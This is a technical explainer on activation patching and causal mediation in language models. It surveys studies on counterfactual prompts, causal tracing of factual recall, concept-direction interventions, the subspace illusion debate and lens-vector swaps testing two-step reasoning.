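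*How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates the choice of counterfactual prompt with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces information about the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence traces information about the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" can show where the model determines which fact to recall about the Colosseum. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses one kind of counterfactual that changes the correct option's label and another that changes its content. This helps separate the model's choice of an answer from its choice of a letter.

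The stored activation can also be an average over many prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a list of antonyms, "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", and a corrupted list in which "House" and "Eagle" replace "Hot" and "Big". The researchers average each attention head's output over the intact lists, insert this average into the corrupted run, and measure the rise in the probability of "Dirty". Averaging should remove most of what is specific to any one list, so a head whose average produces a large rise probably carries the relation between the words.

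Corrupting the original prompt with random noise is easier than writing a matched prompt. The researcher adds the noise to the embeddings of the key words, which are the vectors that represent them as they enter the network. However, this gives the model vectors that did not occur in its training. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified attention heads in this model that copy the right name to the output. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads showed the same pattern with the names reversed. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between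 the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

This difference affected the patching results. Other heads normally direct the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. Restoring the outputs of these other heads recovered the full logit difference after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half of it (0.49) after noise, probably because the noise had damaged other information that the name-copying heads need. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where a suitable match exists, though they do not claim that results from noise are false.

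The results also depend on which word the experimenter changes. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name-copying heads with most of the techniques, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

### Choosing the outcome

Probability is the easiest outcome to understand, but how much it changes depends heavily on its starting value. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points. Log probability handles small values better, but barely changes once the answer is the model's first choice. The logit difference avoids both problems, and it isn't affected by components that raise the two answers equally, such as one that favours any name. However, the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch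 that merely damages the model may lower that answer's logit, which raises the difference and looks like a recovery. Researchers can catch this by checking the two logits separately.

Zhang and Nanda show that the choice of outcome can determine whether a component is detected. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that make the right name less likely, one of which is head 10 in layer 11. After word replacement, the probability of the original right name averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower this average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant below −0.027. Head 10's effect on the probability was −0.022, so it was missed, although it was detected in the same experiment when the outcome was the logit difference.

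When an answer spans several tokens, the first token may not be enough to identify it. For example, "17" may share its first token with other numbers. The chart-reading study therefore adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer.

### Gender bias, facts and arithmetic

In their 2020 study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues patched neurons and attention heads in versions of GPT-2 with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. For neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". They changed the profession to "man" or "woman" and patched neurons at that word. For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming".

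In GPT-2 small, patching 10 attention heads matched the effect of patching all 144. The other 134 may have had effects that cancelled out, since some heads increased the effect and many reduced it. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the word embedding or the first layer, close to the word that the experimenters had changed.

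The neurons also had a far larger effect together than separately. In GPT-2 small, their individual effects added up to 4.0, but patching them all at once gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues interpret this as synergy, though part of the gap probably comes from their ratio-based measure, on which separate effects multiply rather than add. In a control copy of the model with random weights, the total effect on the profession sentences was only 0.12, so the bias came from training.

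In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they called causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored its activations. In a second run, they added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run. If the model outputs "Seattle" again, restoring that activation was enough to recover the fact.

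Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored clean activations while keeping the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had any effect, while restoring higher layers still had most of its effect. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. The information from the lower layers therefore had to pass through the middle MLPs, and Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs look up facts about the subject.

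The evidence that MLPs process the subject is better than the evidence for any one token or narrow band of layers. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLPs at a time, and when Zhang and Nanda restored them individually, the peak was weak. Restoring three, five or ten together gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. Replacing words instead of adding noise left no prominent peak around layer 16. The outcome measure also changed which token seemed to matter most. With noise, the effects at the subject's last token added up to 1.74 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

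Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, went further in identifying what the patched activations contain. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and wrote 50 pairs of questions for each combination of six templates and four operations. The two questions in a pair had the same wording but different numbers. After patching, they averaged the relative rise in the probability of the inserted result and the relative fall in the probability of the original result.

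They found large effects in the first MLP at the tokens for the numbers, and in middle attention blocks and MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. This suggested that attention brings the numbers to the last token and the later MLPs compute the result. But patching in an MLP's output from another question changes both the numbers and the result, so the effect doesn't show which of them the MLP represents.

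Stolfo and colleagues therefore wrote pairs with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. An MLP that carries the numbers should still have an effect on these pairs, while the effect of one that carries the result should mostly disappear. The researchers summarised each experiment by the later MLPs' share of the effects of all MLPs, with effects measured on a logarithmic scale (this is not the share mediated). In GPT-J, the later MLPs' share at the last token was 40.2% when the results differed and 4.4% when they matched. In three other models, the share fell from 33.5–43.2% to 5.8–7.5%. The effects of the attention blocks kept roughly the same pattern, as expected if those blocks carry the numbers.

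Comparing raw effects between the two experiments would be unfair, because the rise and fall in the outcome measure largely cancel when both questions have the same answer. Comparing MLPs within each experiment avoids part of this problem. The pattern was also weaker for harder questions. After Stolfo and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on sums with three numbers, its later MLPs' share of the effect fell only from 24.7% to 13.6% when both questions had the same answer.

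The same MLPs accounted for just 8.7% of the effects when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it recalled facts. Stolfo and colleagues also compared the 400 most influential neurons in layer 19 across tasks. Half were the same for sums in digits and sums in words, compared with 22–23% for sums and number retrieval. For sums and facts, the overlap was 9–10%, as expected by chance.

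### Causal tracing on speech

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, which extends the text model Llama 2 to speech. They converted Meng and colleagues' factual prompts to audio with a speech synthesiser and kept the prompts that SpiritLM completed correctly or nearly so. To check the audio, they transcribed it with a small speech recogniser, which got 19% of the words wrong. They considered this good for sentences full of proper names.

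The subject is harder to locate in speech than in text. SpiritLM receives audio as a sequence of sound tokens, with nothing to mark where "Space Needle" begins and ends. Modica and colleagues found the subject's sound tokens with forced alignment, which matches segments of a recording to its transcript. They added noise to those tokens, restored activations from the clean run, and grouped the effects by transcript word to compare speech with text.

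Modica and colleagues report results for 754 prompts. On text, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like the text model it was built from, with strong effects at the subject in early and middle layers and at the last token in upper layers. On speech, the effects were much smaller and more spread out, although some remained around the subject in the MLPs and attention blocks. They conclude that the mechanism for recalling facts carries over only partly to speech.

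The weaker trace could have other causes. Modica and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it comes from the experimental conditions or from a poor mapping between speech and text. A spoken name also spans many sound tokens, so restoring one may recover less of the name than restoring a text token does, even if the model recalls the fact in the same way. The researchers also compare indirect effects without dividing by the total effect, so a model that is less confident about spoken facts would also produce a weaker trace.

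### Why a whole activation is an uninformative mediator

These experiments mostly replace whole vectors, and some of the largest effects they can produce are guaranteed in advance. For instance, replacing the whole residual stream at one layer always reproduces the entire effect, even in a network with random weights.

Patching one position at a time avoids this in the middle layers, but not at the input or the last layer. If the prompts differ in a single token, patching that token's embedding is equivalent to changing the prompt, so the effect is again 100%. Vig and colleagues likewise note that patching all the neurons at the changed word gives the total effect by definition. At the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the last position alone, so patching that position also gives the full effect. Meng and colleagues accordingly describe strong effects just before the prediction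 as unsurprising. Only the layers in between can show where and when the model moves the information.

A strong effect near the end may also come from the finished answer. Suppose that patching the last position in a late layer changes the answer to the spider prompt from 8 to 6. The patched vector might contain "honeybee", which later layers use to look up the number of legs, or it might already contain "6". One way to distinguish these cases would be to patch from "The number of wings on the animal that makes honey is", whose answer is 4. An answer of 6 would mean that the vector contained the animal and later layers looked up its number of legs. An answer of 4 would be less conclusive, because the vector might contain either the finished number or both the animal and the question about wings.

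Restoring a late component's clean activation also brings in the results of all the clean computation that led to it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. If random words replace the prompt, restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", even though that activation depended on the head's output. Restoring the head's output alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing.

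This also makes negative results hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-specialists, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The head in the example is an exception because it carries "Nobel" but still fails the test. Backup pathways can also hide a component's effect.

Patching replaces everything that the vector represents at that position, so even a large effect in a middle layer shows where the relevant information is but not which concept produces the effect. To measure how much of the effect comes from the animal concept, a researcher has to replace only the part of the vector that represents the animal.

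## How can one concept be changed without changing everything else?

To find out how much of the change from 8 to 6 passes through the animal, a researcher has to put the honeybee's identity into the spider run and leave the rest of the activation alone. Suppose that the concept varies along a direction $v$ of length 1. Let $h$ be the activation on the spider prompt and $h'$ the activation at the same place on the honeybee prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patched activation as

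$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v.$$

The mediator is now the single number $v^\top h$, which takes its value from the honeybee run, while the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was. If a concept needs several directions, the researcher makes them the columns of a matrix $P$, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, and replaces $h$ with $h + PP^\top(h' - h)$. The definitions of direct and indirect effects stay the same, but finding the right $v$ is difficult.

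### Directions found from activations alone

The simplest method is a difference of means. The researcher collects activations from a set of prompts $D_+$ that imply a spider and a set $D_-$ that imply other animals, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x).$$

The result, scaled to length 1, contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If every spider prompt mentions webs, the direction is partly a direction for webs, so patching along it changes both concepts.

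A probe's weight vector is another candidate, but the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose the concept adds $(1, 0)$ to a two-dimensional activation, and some unrelated quantity adds equal amounts to both coordinates. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the unrelated quantity, so its weights point along $(1, -1)$. Patching along that direction moves the activation by $(0.5, -0.5)$. This makes only half of the concept's change to the first coordinate and also changes the second, which the concept does not affect.

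A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and most of the strengths $f_i(h)$ are zero. A researcher looks at the texts on which feature $i$ is strong, decides that it represents spiders, and patches it by adding $(f_i(h') - f_i(h))\,d_i$ to $h$. The label is a judgement about examples, and the dictionary may split one animal over several features, in which case patching one of them gives too small an effect.

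### Removing a concept and swapping two

Ablation needs no second prompt. For a direction $v$ of length 1, projection removal is

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (v^\top h)\,v = (I - vv^\top)\,h,$$

after which $v^\top h_{\text{ablated}} = 0$.

A concept swap exchanges two concepts within one activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the algebra. Put the directions for the original concept and its replacement side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ and compute

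$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr),$$

where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The entries of $c$ are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ whose sum comes closest to $h$. The added vector lies in the plane of the two directions, so the part of $h$ perpendicular to that plane doesn't change.

For example, let the spider direction be $(1, 0)$ and the ant direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. They overlap, as directions for similar animals might. An activation with four units of spider and one of ant is $h = 4(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 0.8)$. Then

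$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad V^{\dagger} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \quad c = V^\dagger h = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Exchanging the entries gives one unit of spider and four of ant, so $h_{\text{patched}} = 1(1, 0) + 4(0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 3.2)$.

The pseudoinverse is needed because the spider and ant directions overlap. Projecting $h$ onto each direction separately gives 4.6 for spider and 3.4 for ant, since much of the spider component also counts towards ant. If the researcher swapped those two numbers instead, by subtracting 1.2 units of spider and adding 1.2 units of ant, the activation would become $(4.12, 1.76)$. Spider would still have the larger projection, at 4.12 compared with 3.88 for ant.

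A swap and a patch from a second prompt test slightly different things. The swap makes "ant" exactly as strong as "spider" was, whereas a real ant prompt might produce a weaker or stronger value. The swap is a good test of whether the direction has the right content, because it should produce a particular new answer. Measuring the indirect effect requires a patch, which uses the value that the counterfactual prompt actually produces.

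### Removing all of a concept or sparing the others

The same two directions show why a clean removal is hard. Projecting spider out of $(4.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(0, 0.8)$, which has no projection on spider but a projection of only 0.64 on ant, whereas one unit of ant alone would give 1. Setting the spider coefficient to zero instead leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$. This keeps the whole ant component, but the result still has a projection of 0.6 on spider, which a probe along that direction would detect.

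Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention transforms the representation of the target property, and selectivity is how little it affects other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe with a control task, is a different quantity.) They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

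$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}.$$

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either one is low. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.6.

Every method Canby and colleagues compared showed a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. An incomplete intervention usually makes the estimated share mediated too low, while an unselective one may attribute to the animal an effect that comes from something else, such as a leg count. More complete and more reliable methods also had more influence on the model's behaviour, so a small effect may be due to a weak method rather than an unimportant concept. Nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than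 linear ones, which suggests that a straight direction doesn't fully capture a concept.

### The Jacobian lens and J-space

A Jacobian lens vector comes from the model's own computation and not from a set of labelled examples. The method asks how a small change to an activation would alter what the model says, now or later in the text. Let $h_t$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_{t'}$ the last layer's activation at position $t'$. The Jacobian $\partial z_{t'} / \partial h_t$ is the matrix of derivatives that turns a small change in $h_t$ into the resulting change in $z_{t'}$. The researchers average it over positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 prompts resembling training text:

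$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_t}\right).$$

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives $W_U J_\ell$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The row for "spider" is the lens vector for spider at that layer. Averaging over many texts matters because the effect of a concept on a single prompt combines the model's general tendency to say the word with the way that prompt uses the concept. On the prompt about legs, strengthening spider may mostly raise the score of "8", but it does so in few other texts, so averaging leaves the tendency to say "spider".

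The researchers read an activation by computing $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_t))$, where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and listing the highest-scoring tokens. They change it by steering with the lens vectors, ablating them or swapping them. In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model answered "Soccer", but when the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby vectors, it answered "Rugby".

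A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the lens vectors may span the entire space, in which case any activation can be written as a combination of them in many ways. J-space therefore includes only sums of at most $k$ lens vectors with non-negative weights, where $k$ is usually 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the point in J-space nearest to it. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

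They then tested how much this small part contributes to what the model reports. For each concept, they built a vector from the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" by subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space component, made of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping the J-space components of two concepts brought the replacement concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for swapping the lens vectors and 5% for swapping the remainders. When they clamped the relevant lens coordinates to their values in the unmodified run, the effect of the remainders fell to zero.

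The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so they have some built-in advantage in verbal reports. The researchers also rescaled all the changes to the same size, which measures each part's effect per unit of length rather than its contribution at its ordinary size. Still, two vectors with the same label can give very different indirect effects, so an estimate for one vector doesn't necessarily apply to the concept. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, unless researchers extend it.

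Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the averaged Jacobian approximates the slope of the best linear prediction of last-layer activations. If $f(h)$ is the average last-layer activation that follows from $h$, this slope is $W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. Stein's lemma implies that the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ if activations are Gaussian, but the two can differ for other distributions. For example, if $f(h) = h^3$ in one dimension and $h$ is a standard Gaussian, the average slope and the best linear slope are both 3. If $h$ is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the best linear slope is 0.6.

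In the model Qwen3-8B, the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from curvature in $f$ both shrank towards the last layer. Yan and colleagues offer this as the reason lens readouts are poor in early layers. They also found that a small fraction of position pairs dominates the average. When they kept only the strongest 20% of pairs, the expected intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. Keeping only 1% lowered this to 16.5. They describe the work as unfinished, and these tests don't show whether a vector that reads a concept more often is also a better one to swap.

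### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a direction against an algorithm that the researcher writes down. The researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network, then changes a variable and its paired part in the same way. If the algorithm describes the network, their outputs should agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which they do.

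For the spider prompt, the algorithm might identify the animal and then look up what the question asks about. If we replace the spider with the honeybee from the prompt about wings, the algorithm answers the question about legs with 6. Patching the model should also give 6 if the patch carries the animal rather than the number of wings.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds the part of the network to pair with a variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as transforming the activation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for everything left over. For many pairs of prompts, the researcher swaps the contents of the candidate "animal" subspace between the two prompts and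 compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent adjusts the transformation to improve the match while the model's weights stay fixed. The original method needs the size of each subspace in advance, but Boundless DAS, an extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size too.

Even when a subspace matches a variable perfectly, what it represents can be unclear. The 2023 paper reported subspaces that perfectly matched a variable for lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). On closer study, those subspaces broke down into representations of the individual words. The subspaces for a simple equality relation did not.

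In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching to locate information and then causal abstraction to identify it. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 cases that it answered correctly.

Patching whole activations showed that information about the character and the container reaches the last token in the middle layers, and that information about the drink reaches it later. It didn't show what the last token had received in those middle layers. Prakash and colleagues hypothesised that the model labels each drink by its order in the story. The last token would receive the label of the right drink, such as "first", and then use it to fetch the drink's name.

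One experiment tested whether the last token's activation contains the answer word or a label for its position in the story. In the original story, beer comes first and coffee second, and coffee is the right answer. In the counterfactual story, tea comes first and is the right answer. If the activation contains the word, patching it from the counterfactual run into the original run should produce "tea". If it contains the label "first", the patch should produce "beer", which is right for neither story. Patching beyond layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases, while patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer". A patch that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce "beer" so reliably.

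They got the same results from a smaller subspace, which they selected by training a mask to favour the answer that the algorithm predicted. Such training can create effects of its own, but patching the whole activation, which requires no training, supports the same conclusion.

Some of the information was in two places. When the story said whether one character could see the other, the model linked that sentence to later tokens. Between layers 24 and 31, patching only the sentence or only the question and answer tokens had no effect, but patching both changed the answer. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between two copies of a label, which the model has to match. Patching one place at a time would have wrongly suggested that neither mattered. The researchers could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves through this link, because each story had only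 two characters.

### The subspace illusion

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that produces the predicted output, but Makelov and colleagues showed that such a direction can work by a route the model doesn't normally use. It can be the sum of two unrelated directions: a disconnected one, which varies between the prompts but has no effect downstream, and a dormant one, which could change the output but doesn't vary between the prompts. Patching along the sum uses the difference between the prompts in the disconnected part to change the dormant part, which then changes the output.

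Their toy network turns a number $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output as $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant (always 0). Patching from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to transfer the input perfectly, although it leaves the third coordinate unchanged.

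Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences about John and Mary like those that Zhang and Nanda used. The heads that direct the name-copying heads away from the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, and they mainly signal which of the two names came first. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that MLP to transfer the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream after layer 8, by contrast, patching the whole activation reduced the logit difference by 123.6%, and patching along a learned direction reduced it by 140.7%. Further experiments supported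 the view that this direction does carry the signal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to the toy network's third coordinate, $(0, 0, 1)$, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part with no effect on the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect. A faithful direction therefore seems to fail the test.

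That result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1, which is the length the patching formula assumes. If we rescale $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to length 1, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because this toy network's output depends on only one direction. The network therefore can't show that the test distinguishes faithful directions from illusory ones. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the network's hidden layer swaps which direction is faithful and which is illusory.

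The disagreement about real models is harder to resolve. Wu and colleagues argue that activations normally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful representation will often have a disconnected part. They also consider the learned MLP direction a failure to find any relevant structure, because it flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider the logit difference a better measure. Several components share this signal, so a component that consistently shifts half of it matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

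The −8% is the most important number for a mediation claim because it measures the effect of the change that the prompts themselves produce in the MLP. That change did not push the answer towards the wrong name, regardless of what patching one direction in the MLP can do. The MLP might contain two real signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues accept that this explanation is mathematically equivalent to theirs, but think it implausible as a general account, because their results suggest that such directions exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

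Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. Let $\Delta = h' - h$ be the change in the activation and $w$ the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, patching the whole activation has an effect of $w^\top\Delta$, and patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has an effect of $(w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

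In their example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole change has an effect of 1, and so does the direction $(1, 0)$, along which the prompts differ. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate, which the prompts never change. If $w = (0, 1)$, the whole change has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, all of which is illusory.

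Training can favour such directions. Distributed alignment search usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has changed the output as much as changing the prompt would. On film-review prompts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the trained direction in the last activation before the output had three times the effect of changing the prompt (the total effect). When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the total effect, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. At most places within the network, patching the cross-entropy direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, including at some places where the whole-activation patch had no significant effect.

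A researcher should report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the effect of patching the learned direction at the same place. If the direction has the larger effect, the researcher should not count the excess as mediation without further evidence. The total effect is a less suitable ceiling because patching whole activations can have a larger effect. In Pythia-410m, patching only the adjective and verb of a review produced about 120% of the total effect at two layers.

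### Activations that no prompt produces

All these interventions create internal states that the model may never reach by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely creates a state that no prompt can produce. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length has a finite number of possible prompts, so ordinary runs can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space. A steered activation matches one of these points only if the model's weights satisfy an exact equation. For networks built from suitably smooth functions, random initialisation has zero probability of producing such weights, and this remains true after a finite amount of ordinary training.

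The proof covers difference-of-means vectors computed from the model's own activations, with at least two prompts in each set. If someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one position, the two runs almost surely diverge at the next position.

The theorem rules out only exact equality. Changing an activation by a billionth would almost surely make it unreachable too, but nobody would expect the model to behave differently. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to ordinary ones, and their proof doesn't cover models that store numbers at reduced precision. They also ran a search on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, trying every token at each position to reproduce the activation. The search recovered the prompt from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token because no token came close.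 The nearest tokens were usually those of the original prompt, so steering had moved the activation away from its own prompt without bringing it near another.

Mediation analysis can't entirely avoid artificial states, because $Y(x, M(x'))$ combines one prompt with another prompt's mediator. Replacing a whole activation inserts a vector that a real prompt produced, though the surrounding activations may not match it. Replacing one direction creates a new vector, but the concept's strength still comes from a real run. Steering with a large multiple of the direction uses a strength that doesn't come from a real run, so it doesn't measure an indirect effect.

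## Do answers to two-step questions pass through the unspoken middle step?

A model could complete the spider prompt in two steps, through the unspoken animal, or go directly from the words to the number. Suppose a researcher replaces the network's internal representation of the spider with that of another animal. If the model uses the two-step route, its answer should change to the number for the new animal. If it uses the direct route, its answer should stay the same, even if a probe can read "spider" from the activations.

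### Swapping the middle step

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping the lens vectors for spider and ant at every token position changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts with known middle steps, replacing each middle step with a random one from the same category, such as another animal. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice.

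The swap succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the 95% intervals are roughly 40–67% for Haiku and 56–81% for the other two, so the difference between the models could be due to chance. The rates are still far too high for damage to explain. A damaged model might stop saying "8", but it would rarely give the answer that fits a randomly chosen replacement, except in categories with very few possible answers.

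A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its answer without the middle step, or the lens vector may be a poor match for the model's representation of the concept. A related experiment suggests that the match matters. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that name the concept openly, such as "the capital of France is", with four questions per category. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and the success rate varied a good deal between categories.

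The middle step can also be a planned word, such as a rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned the rhyme "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping the vectors for "fight" and "light" changed the ending to "morning light." The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning," so the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

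In another experiment, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to reply with one letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" at the end of the happy prompt and "switch" at the end of the sad one, although both prompts mentioned both strategies. The researchers then replaced each prompt's strategy directions with those of the other. The happy prompt now produced B, and the sad prompt produced A. This is closer to a mediation experiment than the spider swap, because the two prompts are counterfactuals of each other and the change worked in both directions.

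### Does the spider vector already contain the 8?

The lens vector for spider might overlap with the vector for "8", and the vector for ant with the vector for "6". Swapping the two animal vectors would then change the answer directly, without the model looking up leg counts.

To test this, the researchers swapped either the middle concepts (spider and ant) or the answers (8 and 6) in Sonnet 4.5, at different ranges of layers. The swap of the middle concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent in depth. If it worked only because it brought in some of the answer, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth. The earlier effect is what one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

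The comparison covers only the prompts on which the swap succeeded. Because it uses a median, some of those successes could still come from overlap with the answer.

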